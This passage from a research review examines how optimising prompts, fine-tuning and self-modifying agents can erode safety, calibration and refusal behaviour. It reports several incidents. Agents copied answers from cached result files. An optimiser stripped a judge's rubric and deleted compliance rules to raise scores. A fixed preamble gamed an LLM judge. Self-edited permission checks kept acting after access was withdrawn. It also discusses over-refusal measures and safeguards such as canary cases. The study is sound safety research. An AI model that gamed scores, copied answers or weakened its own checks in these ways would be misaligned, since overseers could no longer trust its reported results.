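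An optimiser seems able to improve a model's calibration when it gets feedback on it. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to state its confidence and gave the optimiser the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better). On HotpotQA, a version of GEPA with confidence feedback raised accuracy from 57.6% to 66.8% and lowered the Brier score from 0.410 to 0.296.

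Much of that fall in the Brier score follows from the improved accuracy alone. A model that always claims 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate. Here that score would have dropped from 0.424 to 0.332, which accounts for 0.092 of the total fall of 0.114. The method that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues propose did better with GPT-5 as the optimiser, lowering the Brier score by 0.197 and the error rate by 0.129. Confidence itself therefore improved in that run, though by less than the Brier scores suggest.

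Hand-written prompts for reducing sycophancy show how improving one behaviour can damage another. *FIGS* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Astra, in conversations where users press a view while disclosing something personal. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy the most, but the models then failed to acknowledge the disclosure in 8% to 42% of samples. A second prompt asked for the same firmness with proportionate warmth. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it cut sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9%, and the model failed to acknowledge the disclosure in at most 2 of 110 samples. The factual prompt cut sycophancy by a further 17.5 percentage points but raised the rate of those failures by 40.9 points. An optimiser scored only on sycophancy would choose the factual prompt.

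### Tuning a safety instruction

When a developer instead tunes a prompt to make a model refuse harmful requests, the side effect is over-refusal. A prompt can raise refusals by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it more willing to refuse any request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these two effects. In tests with fixed user requests, the prompts had larger and more consistent effects on the model's willingness to refuse than on its ability to tell the requests apart.

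Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two apart with a quantity called d′:

> d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard normal curve. If a prompt only lowers the model's threshold for refusing, both rates rise and d′ stays the same.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tried to tune a safety instruction so that it would act on harmful requests and stay dormant on harmless ones. Their method needs access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Let A₀ be a list of activations just before the model starts to reply without the instruction, and A₁ the same list with it. The strength of the instruction is then:

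> λ = (A₁ · A₀) / (A₀ · A₀)

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A value near 1 means that the instruction has little effect. The optimiser searches for text that makes the following loss as small as possible:

> loss = −(average of λ² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − λ²)² on harmless requests)

The number ρ sets how heavily the loss penalises any effect on harmless requests. With ρ at 5 or below, the model complied with under 2% of harmful requests but refused over half of the harmless ones. With ρ at 1,000 or more, it behaved much as it did under the original instruction. A developer who left out this penalty would be tuning for refusals alone and could expect results like those with ρ at 5 or below.

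The main tests used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The model complied with 13.8% of the harmful requests and refused 19.6% of the harmless ones under the original one-sentence instruction. The table shows changes from these rates in percentage points.

| Change to the instruction | Compliance with harmful requests | Over-refusal | 95% interval for over-refusal |
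|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned readable suffix | −3.75 | +5.96 | – |
| Tuned readable suffix | −2.96 | −0.82 | −9.58 to +7.94 |
| Tuned suffix of arbitrary tokens | −2.81 | −3.59 | −6.23 to −0.94 |
| Instruction replaced by tuned numbers | −3.86 | −4.04 | −6.98 to −1.10 |

The tuned readable suffix is the closest to what a prompt optimiser produces. Its result looks good on both measures, but the data don't show that over-refusal stayed the same. The average change is close to zero, and the interval runs from a large fall, with the model refusing 10% of harmless requests, to a large rise, with it refusing 27.5%, two fifths more than before.

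The interval is wide because there were only five repeats and their results varied. With five repeats, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, so a half-width of 8.76 points implies a standard error of 3.2 points. The change in over-refusal therefore varied between repeats with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The repeats also reused the same 100 harmless requests, so the interval doesn't account for how results might differ with other requests.

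Dherin and colleagues also chose this suffix after trying 65 readable candidates on the test requests, so its figures are probably a little better than they would be on new requests. Of the 65, 31 lowered both rates. One would expect about that many if the suffixes reliably reduced harmful compliance and had no consistent effect on over-refusal.

Their figures are also consistent with the finding about readiness to refuse. Adding the original instruction to a model that had none raised refusals of harmful requests from 73.5% to 86.2% and of harmless ones from 11.6% to 19.6%. By the formula above, d′ rose only from 1.82 to 1.95. The untuned suffix left d′ at about 1.94, so its extra refusals came entirely from greater readiness to refuse. The tuned suffix raised d′ to 2.12, which suggests that the model was separating the two kinds of request better. But if over-refusal really rose by 7.94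 points, d′ would be 1.83, lower than before.

The evidence for a gain on both measures is stronger for the last two rows of the table, but an ordinary prompt optimiser would not produce either, because one is a string of tokens that nobody would write and the other isn't text. Dherin and colleagues also found that the benefits did not carry over uniformly to other safety benchmarks.

### Wording and length

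A tuned prompt is often a longer, reworded version of the original, so tests that vary only wording and length offer indirect evidence about the effects of tuning. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) found that small rewordings mattered less than the choice of worked examples and the presence of explicit safety language. For GPT-4.1, changing the model's role from a safety-conscious assistant to a "typical reasonable adult" raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 30% to 40%. An optimiser that replaced the role to suit a benchmark could cause a similar loss of safety even if it left the prompt's rules unchanged.

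Deliberate attacks show more clearly how far a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) found that optimisers aimed at harmful output can greatly weaken the safeguards of both open and proprietary models. This finding gives no estimate of what happens when an optimiser rewards correct arithmetic.

Prompt length alone has affected models very differently. Researchers wrote 200 versions of a published scenario that presses a model to take part in insider trading. The versions kept the original's meaning but ranged from much shorter to much longer. Each was run 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 2 assisted more often as the text approached the original length and continued to do so in much longer versions. Claude Haiku 3 assisted most often near the original length.

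For some models, the scenario's exact wording mattered more than its length. Llama 3.3 assisted in over 85% of runs with the published wording but in about 1% with shorter versions. A developer who tested a tuned prompt on that scenario alone could easily mistake an effect of the scenario's wording for an effect of the tuning.

These experiments lengthened the scenario, whereas an optimiser adds unrelated instructions around a safety rule. They also used only one scenario and models that have since been replaced. They don't establish whether a model follows a safety rule less reliably when it is one line among two hundred, though the result for Claude Sonnet 4 shows that extra length doesn't always weaken refusals.

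## Reports from systems in use

The researchers in the previous section tested prompts that no customer relied on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automated prompt optimisation in production, for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. It describes some of the same incidents as Wahi's framework paper, which separates the intended reward from the score, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

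### The test suites

The field report covers ten test suites with 9 to 100 cases each. Nine concern legal and commercial documents, and the tenth consists of 54 directories of code. Seven of the ten deal with compliance policy and have fewer than 20 cases each.

In a compliance case, the agent reads a contract clause that a human reviewer has already assessed. It gets separate scores for deciding whether the clause breaks the policy, for picking out the offending text and for its explanation. Software scores the extracted text by its overlap with the reviewer's choice, and an LLM judge compares the agent's explanation with the reviewer's. In free-form tasks, such as editing a contract, an LLM judge checks the output against a written description of what it should contain.

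Wahi ran two kinds of optimisation loop. One tuned the prompt of an agent that does this work. The other tuned the prompt of an LLM judge that rates code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. Senior engineers gave the reference ratings for 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39.

### Four incidents

In an early version of the judge-tuning loop, a prompt with no rating instructions at all beat every other candidate. It happened in four steps:

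1. The model revising the judge's prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder.
2. Without a rubric, the judge wrote loose prose that lacked the rating fields the software expected.
3. The parser hit errors and, without reporting them, entered a default rating of 3 for every quality.
4. A flat 3 lay closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 of a point to 0.92, and the loop selected the prompt.

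A constant rating can have a lower average error than a judge that rates each item separately. In an invented example, engineers rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge is off by 1.25 points on average. A constant 3 is off by only 0.5, although it carries no information about which directory is better. The incident is reward hacking, since the score improved through a fault in the parser while the judge lost all ability to do its task. It is not a side effect, because the benchmark was meant to measure how well the judge rated code.

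The incident closest to a side effect began with an error in a program that turned reviewers' feedback into reference answers. If a particular string was missing from the metadata, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly flagged that one agreement lacked tax clauses its jurisdiction requires, but the judge followed the wrong label and marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct answer as a fault and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt.

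On the mislabelled agreement, this made the agent worse at the task but raised its score. Because the deleted rules had applied to every contract, the agent may now also fail to notice when a contract outside the suite lacks the tax clauses, and this would not affect its score. Wahi calls the tuned agent objectively worse at the task but doesn't report how many violations it later missed.

Han and Kim found that the key phrases of nearly all their requirements survived tuning. This seems to conflict with this incident, but their score ignored those requirements, whereas here the wrong label meant that the tax rules lowered the score. The penalty need not be large. Suppose two contracts in a suite lack the tax clauses, and one is labelled correctly and the other wrongly. Deleting the rules loses one point and gains one. Wahi's current acceptance rule keeps a revision if the pass rate on the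 training cases does not fall, so it would keep the deletion. It would also keep any other edit that leaves the score unchanged, whatever the edit does to unmeasured behaviour.

The pass rate that rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without any improvement in precision was for the agent's explanations. The optimised prompt instructed the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge scored highly. This is reward hacking without any loss of ability, but it has a small side effect because readers have to get past the preamble each time.

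Some of that rise, from 23.1% to 80.0%, may come from the judge grading different sets of cases before and after the change. Only the compliance suites have marks for explanations, and none has more than 19 cases. In a single suite of that size, 23.1% must be 3 of 13 cases, while 80.0% must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. The two sets of cases therefore differed, unless Wahi pooled several suites.

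In the remaining incident the agent cheated, but the optimiser played no part. In early runs, agents could read files and worked in folders that still held the results of previous evaluations. An agent would list the folder, open a results file, find the expected answer to the current case and copy it. On the contract-analysis suite these runs scored 47 out of 47. After Wahi removed the cached files and the file tools, the same agent scored 32, or 68.1%. Five other suites showed the same pattern, and on one of them the score after the removal was 6 out of 17.

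This is also reward hacking, but it hid a lack of ability rather than causing one. It would also have left an optimiser with no score differences to work from, since every prompt gets full marks when the agent can copy the answers. The 31.9-point gap may slightly overstate the cheating, because the clean runs also removed tools that some prompts relied on. In one baseline without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a reference file first.

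Wahi's loop fixed those four cases in two attempts. The first added an instruction below the order, telling the agent not to call file tools when it had none, and fixed two cases. The second put nearly the same instruction at the top of the section, worded as an override, and all four passed. Because position and wording changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered. But it suggests that an optimiser could weaken a safety rule without deleting it, by putting a more emphatic instruction above it.

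### Safeguards

Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. It has four parts:

- The Critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses them, but may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer drafts a revision from the diagnosis, but cannot run tests or apply its draft.
- The Teacher, an LLM judge, grades the text of the draft.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies approved changes. It is the only part with tools, so the other three cannot look up answers.

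The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks on each draft before the Teacher sees it. It rejects a draft that adds more than one worked example, makes more than two edits to the instructions (five for a larger restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the declared output format. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If the draft passes the checks and the Teacher approves it, the Orchestrator applies it, runs the tests again and reverses the change if the pass rate drops.

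Wahi ranks mechanical checks above LLM judges because the judges made serious errors. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. Rewriting the rubric four times never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 25 of 54 directories. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 28. Wahi takes this as evidence that constraints work where instructions fail. That may be right, but a gain of three directories in a single run is weak evidence.

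The Orchestrator also sets aside held-out cases once, at the start, and reads only the overall score on them. Suites with fewer than 20 cases get no held-out set, so none of the seven compliance suites has one. On the 100-case suite, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 10.5 points is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case.

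*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how misleading such small suites can be. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeatedly rewrote its own prompt for two classification tasks, TREC and Banking 77, starting from a prompt that already worked well. The table shows the average change over four runs, in percentage points.

| Items used to score each prompt | TREC: reported gain | TREC: held-out change | Banking 77: reported gain | Banking 77: held-out change |
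|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 items, about the size of a typical compliance suite in Wahi's report, the entire reported gain came from selecting a prompt that had scored well by chance. A developer who deploys such a prompt gets its side effects without any real improvement.

### Canary cases

A canary case is a test that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident, through a faulty case in the contract-analysis suite. The case's reference answer treated the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract produces that answer, so an honest agent could score at most 46 out of 47. The agents that copied from the cached files scored 47, which revealed the copying.

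Wahi now plants one such case in each suite, and a perfect score triggers an audit for leaked answers. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same principle to whole benchmarks. It alters programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification, then counts every pass as cheating. This measures how often cheating occurs, whereas a single planted case can only indicate a possible problem. Both methods can detect shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

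An agent that copied answers selectively could still fail the canary and go undetected. A canary also would not have caught the vocabulary trick or the deleted tax rules, since neither change helps an agent pass an impossible case. The developer also needs to keep the canary out of the training cases. Otherwise the Critic would be given the agent's failure on it to diagnose, and the optimiser might add a rule to flag full stops, creating a new side effect.

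### What the safeguards caught

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi's system logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 | On one suite it fell from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| New text told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | The scan looks for known phrases |
| Too many new worked examples | 2 | The Optimizer's own instructions allowed three, but the check allowed one |
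| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 | The incident with the default rating of 3 |
| Agent passed the canary case | 1 | The agent had copied a cached answer |

Wahi counts each of the 13 as a corrupted or harmful change that did not go ahead. That count seems too high. Elsewhere the report states that the loop selected the placeholder prompt and that only a human audit caught it. The two rejections for worked examples came from a mismatch between two sets of rules and may not have stopped anything harmful.

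The six reversals are the most informative entry because the Teacher had read and approved each reversed change. Only rerunning the suite revealed the damage. Reading a prompt was also an unreliable guide to its effects in the experiments on planted faults and harmless-looking text.

Rerunning the same suite cannot reveal a side effect, and neither can most of the other safeguards. The main exception is the scan for instructions to read files or run commands. An agent that opens any file a contract mentions is more exposed to hidden instructions, whether or not its score changes. Three drafts contained such instructions in about 50 iterations, which suggests that an optimiser will sometimes propose risky text without being asked. However, the scan would miss unfamiliar phrasing, and the report includes no test of how the agent would have behaved under the rejected drafts.

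The deletion of the tax rules would probably pass all the mechanical checks, because it adds no examples, can fit within the edit limit, leaves the output format alone and raises the pass rate. It could also raise the score on a held-out set labelled by the same faulty program. Only the Teacher could reject the deletion, and it had approved the six changes that lowered the pass rate.

Outsiders cannot check these incidents, because the report has one author and the systems and data are private. Wahi ran each test once, with models from a single family, and recorded failures as they turned up instead of searching for them systematically. There was no control group without the safeguards, and a comparison with another optimiser is to appear in a separate paper. The incidents are therefore good evidence that such failures occur in real work, but they do not show how often they occur or how much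 harm PROCTOR prevented.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The two best-known public incidents of this kind are relevant to narrower parts of the argument, although neither involved a prompt optimiser. One is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

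OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the results of the company's standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well.

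The user trial was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well in it. Held-out sets have the same weakness in prompt tuning, because they are scored on the same metric that the optimiser is trying to raise.

Sycophancy was only partly a side effect here, since agreeable answers probably earned more approval and training would then have rewarded them directly. However, the tests that decided the launch did not measure sycophancy, so their good results did not reveal the change. OpenAI altered the model's weights, so the incident provides little evidence about how often tuning a prompt has the same result. The company changed the system prompt only as part of the repair, on the Sunday night, before the full rollback. It says that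 this removed much of the harm, but gives no figures.

### Grok's instructions

The other incident did come from a prompt. On the night of 7 July 2025, a software update at xAI added outdated instructions to the prompt of its Grok bot, which answers posts on the social network X. The bot then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

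Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the cause. The company ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to set aside its core values to be engaging.

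*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, lists eleven added instructions. The lines about tone and engagement appear under the heading "Formatting", next to instructions to omit links and answer in the language of the post. A reviewer might well question the line about causing offence but accept the other two as matters of style. In Moon's experiments, a request for brevity sharply changed how often models admitted ignorance, which is a similar reason to test formatting instructions as carefully as any others.

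xAI also said in the statement that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that other services using Grok models were unaffected. That makes the prompt the likely cause, although xAI has an interest in a narrow explanation and the statement includes no results from the ablations. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

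xAI says that it normally tests the bot's system prompt before release. In this case the extra lines came from a separate part of the software, so a test of the intended prompt would have missed them. The same could happen to a developer who tests a tuned prompt on its own and then deploys it inside a program that adds more text.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic comparison of Grok's prompts. New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination.

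People at xAI wrote those prompts, and the company wanted Grok's politics to change, so most of the shift was intended. But some answers changed on subjects well beyond the wording of the instructions. According to The Decoder, xAI instructed Grok on 11 July to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly. Grok's answer to how many genders there are went from potentially infinite on 8 July to two by 11 July.

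## Evidence from fine-tuning and self-modifying agents

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. Self-modifying agents change their own weights, memory, tools or code as they work. Researchers have tested both for loss of safety more often than they have tested optimised prompts. Like prompt optimisation, these methods optimise for a narrow objective, usually with no penalty for reducing safety. But most of them change parts of the system that a prompt optimiser leaves alone, so their results apply to prompt optimisation only if the same cause is present there.

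### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general questions and answers. They used versions of two data sets, Dolly and Alpaca, that leave out safety-related questions. They trained each model on each data set five times, with different random seeds, then gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and measured the share it fulfilled.

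That share rose substantially for every pairing, and further training either raised it again or left it at the higher level. Chance also had a large effect. After four passes through Dolly with the same settings, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Results also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

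To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer than the untuned model. The training procedure was the same both times, so the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the increase in harmfulness.

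The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the releases without "Instruct" in their names, which have not had that training. If the experiments used those releases, the models had less safety training to lose, and part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions of any kind.

After Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests. The service's log shows a check against usage policies, and they suspect that OpenAI also adds safety measures of its own. Yet a version tuned on Dolly produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult. They did not see such outputs from the untuned model, and a count of refusals would have missed them.

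Ordinary harmless data did much less damage in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. An LLM judge scored responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, the models' average scores on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, ranged from 1.00 to 1.13.

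Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmless questions so that the model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original answers. Fine-tuning on these raised the averages to between 2.08 and 2.82, although a content filter flagged none of the examples as harmful. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples raised the averages to about 4.6 or 4.7. They think that the rewritten examples raised the averages by training the model to answer questions it would have refused, and that this change can spread to harmful requests.

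They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into harmless prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the model refused those prompts before fine-tuning, and how often it failed to refuse harmful requests afterwards.

| Keywords inserted | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmful requests not refused after |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |
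| Four, all at the end | 94% | 5% |

When the keywords always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore them there and otherwise refuse as before. It can't use this shortcut when the keywords are scattered, so it becomes less likely to refuse in general. Each row comes from one training run, but the gap between 69% and 5% is too large to be ordinary variation between seeds.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the earlier conjecture, that worked examples weaken refusals merely because none of them shows a refusal. The ordinary Alpaca examples also paired questions with helpful answers but did little harm. The damage came from examples that answered questions the model would have refused.

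A prompt optimiser can raise the score by discouraging refusals only if the model refuses some of the benchmark's questions, so this can't raise the score on school mathematics. If a benchmark has 100 harmless pharmacy questions and the model declines 12 because they mention overdoses, an instruction to stop declining could earn up to 12 points. The instruction "never decline a question" would probably also reduce refusals elsewhere, while "answer questions about the doses of licensed medicines" might not. Wang and colleagues changed weights, not instructions, so their study is a reason to test for this effect in prompt optimisation but not a basis for predicting the result.

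### Models that train themselves

In self-training, a model sets itself problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) ran two such methods, one for mathematics and one for reasoning about code, on three small models for 500 steps each, and measured refusals on AdvBench. With the mathematics method, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3 4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma 2 2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. The code method gave a similar pattern.

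Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to do more damage, but they describe the rates as stabilising at around 70–75%, so these runs do not show a continuing collapse.

The paper tests two remedies. Adding a safety reward to the objective reduced the loss of refusals but also reduced the gain in ability. The second remedy, the paper's own method, identifies the internal features that drive refusals, under 2% of the total, and penalises changes to them. With it, the refusal rate stayed above 95% and ability improved about as much as in unconstrained training. The paper gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it is unclear which setting produced the main results. At 0.8, the model refused up to 18% of harmless requests, and stronger penalties raised that rate sharply.

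Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found the same direction of change in larger models. Every model they tested that had trained on self-generated data became less safe, even though the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safe-response rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

A prompt optimiser cannot damage a model this way because it does not change the weights, but it could still weaken refusals. Refusing depends on the features that are active while the model reads a request, and the surrounding text affects those features. When Liu and colleagues switched off the refusal features in a running Llama model, without retraining it, refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%.

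### Memory and workflow

The closest evidence on tuned prompts comes from agents whose underlying model does not change. SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarises its past attempts as strategies and adds these strategies to the context of later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on 50 programming problems. They then tested the model with and without the strategies on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

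They also tested AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to chain several model calls. AFlow started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks. The researchers kept the workflow that scored best. The table shows both results on the malicious requests.

| Agent | Refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
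| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Starting workflow | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Optimised workflow | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Optimised workflow with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

With memory, SE-Agent refused 87 of the 160 requests, down from 159, and 33 attacks succeeded. In the other 40, the model neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a success, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in usable malware. The change is still very large, given that the experiment only added text about solving ordinary programming problems.

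The warning told the model to treat its memories as reference material and to decide independently. It restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests that agents rely too much on past experience, and the warning's partial success fits that. But the memory also made the context longer and filled it with talk of completing code. A comparison with equally long, unrelated text could separate these causes.

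Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed that a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had learned to reassure people and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with the memory and in none without it. A warning reduced this to 51.4%. Like the deliberately flawed scores discussed earlier, these histories were built to reward the wrong behaviour, so the results show that models are susceptible to them but not how often real agents' memories contain such histories.

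In a customer service simulation, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly. The agent stayed safe until round 60, by which time it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was a single simulation with ten test questions. If prompt optimisation behaves similarly, one accepted revision could introduce the whole side effect, and a test of an earlier version would miss it.

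Two other studies of memory show why the choice of comparison matters. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through a stream of emails and found that unsafe behaviour rose in agents both with and without memory, because the emails themselves had changed. It therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the amount of harmless memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents without memory were significantly safer than agents with it, but its memories contained biased or misleading material, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary memories.

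The AFlow experiment also resembles prompt optimisation because it used a benchmark score to choose which version to keep. The optimised workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and then called the model again to pick the best. On malicious requests, this final call tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was often more harmful.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each of the three answers is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently, and the last call picks a refusal only when it has nothing else to choose from. The workflow then refuses only if all three answers are refusals:

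> 0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. Refusals could therefore almost disappear without any single answer becoming less likely to be a refusal. The close match may be partly luck, though. The experiment used a setting with little randomness, so three answers to the same request would often agree. The selection step alone would then lower refusals by less. Other changes in the workflow may also have reduced refusals.

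Shao and colleagues also report that agents built on eight models created and reused insecure tools in 65.5% of test cases on average. That experiment had no earlier version of the agent to compare with, so it measures a hazard of letting agents write tools, not a side effect of optimising the agents.

### Agents that edit their own code

Testing for safety during optimisation is not enough if the tests go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. The edits were usually meant to make the programs run more efficiently. Unlike the optimisers in the previous experiments, the optimiser here tested safety by requiring each program to block forbidden actions and complete permitted ones.

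One way to save money is to check a permission once, store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the original tests. The researchers then let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token, and programs using a stored answer kept acting after the permission was withdrawn. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, while the original programs, which checked every time, remained correct. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to block permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

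Zhang and colleagues then examined why unsafe programs stayed in use after new tests had exposed them. They found two causes:

- Some search systems kept ranking programs by their old scores. In 22 of 48 runs, this left an unsafe program in charge although the archive held a correct one. Rescoring the archive under the new tests removed all 22 failures on the main test suite, though 3 of the 48 final programs still failed on new combinations of events.
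- Some systems kept the current program whenever they rejected every proposed replacement, even if the current program had failed too. Returning to the correct original ended the unsafe behaviour in every such case.

It also helped to edit the original program rather than the failed version. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of further edits to the failed version, compared with one after edits to the original. The advantage varied between models, and Devstral 2 repaired all its programs either way. With full testing throughout, the final programs were correct and still cut running costs by over 43% on average, before counting the cost of the tests.

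These experiments involved no prompts, but the two faults in selection do not depend on what the system is editing. If a developer adds harmful requests to a benchmark and resumes a search from saved prompts without rescoring them, the old scores do not measure how those prompts handle harmful requests. Similarly, a prompt that was safe when an assistant could only read email may be unsafe once the assistant can send email. The figure of 22 out of 24, however, depends on a rule chosen to expose a particular shortcut and should not be read as a failure rate for prompts.

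### How far the comparison with prompts holds

Memory is closer to a prompt than to trained weights in most of the ways that matter here.

| | Weights | Memory | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Numbers inside the model | Records of past tasks that the agent adds to the context | Instructions that apply to every conversation |
| What drives the change | Training examples or rewards | The tasks the agent happens to meet and the feedback on them | The score on the target benchmark |
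| Whether a person can read it | No | Yes | Yes |
| How to undo it | Restore a saved copy of the model | Delete the entries | Restore the starting prompt |
| Effect on earlier safety training | May overwrite it | Leaves it in place but may weaken its influence | Leaves it in place but may weaken its influence |

Of these methods, only AFlow and the code-editing systems repeatedly generate alternatives and keep the better ones, as prompt optimisers do. Fine-tuning trains the model towards fixed answers, and SE-Agent builds its memory from the tasks it has worked on, so neither can be used to estimate selection drift.

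A prompt is easier to undo than trained weights, mainly because a developer can remove one sentence and keep the rest. With weights, the simple remedy is to return to an earlier copy, which loses the improvement too. But the developer must first notice the problem, and neither SE-Agent's programming strategies nor AFlow's selection step gave an obvious reason to suspect that refusals would fall.

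Claude Sonnet 4's refusals in the insider-trading tests suggest that safety training can also limit a prompt's effect. But Qwen3-Coder refused almost every malicious request until it received the memory, so a high refusal rate in one context does not guarantee a high rate in another.

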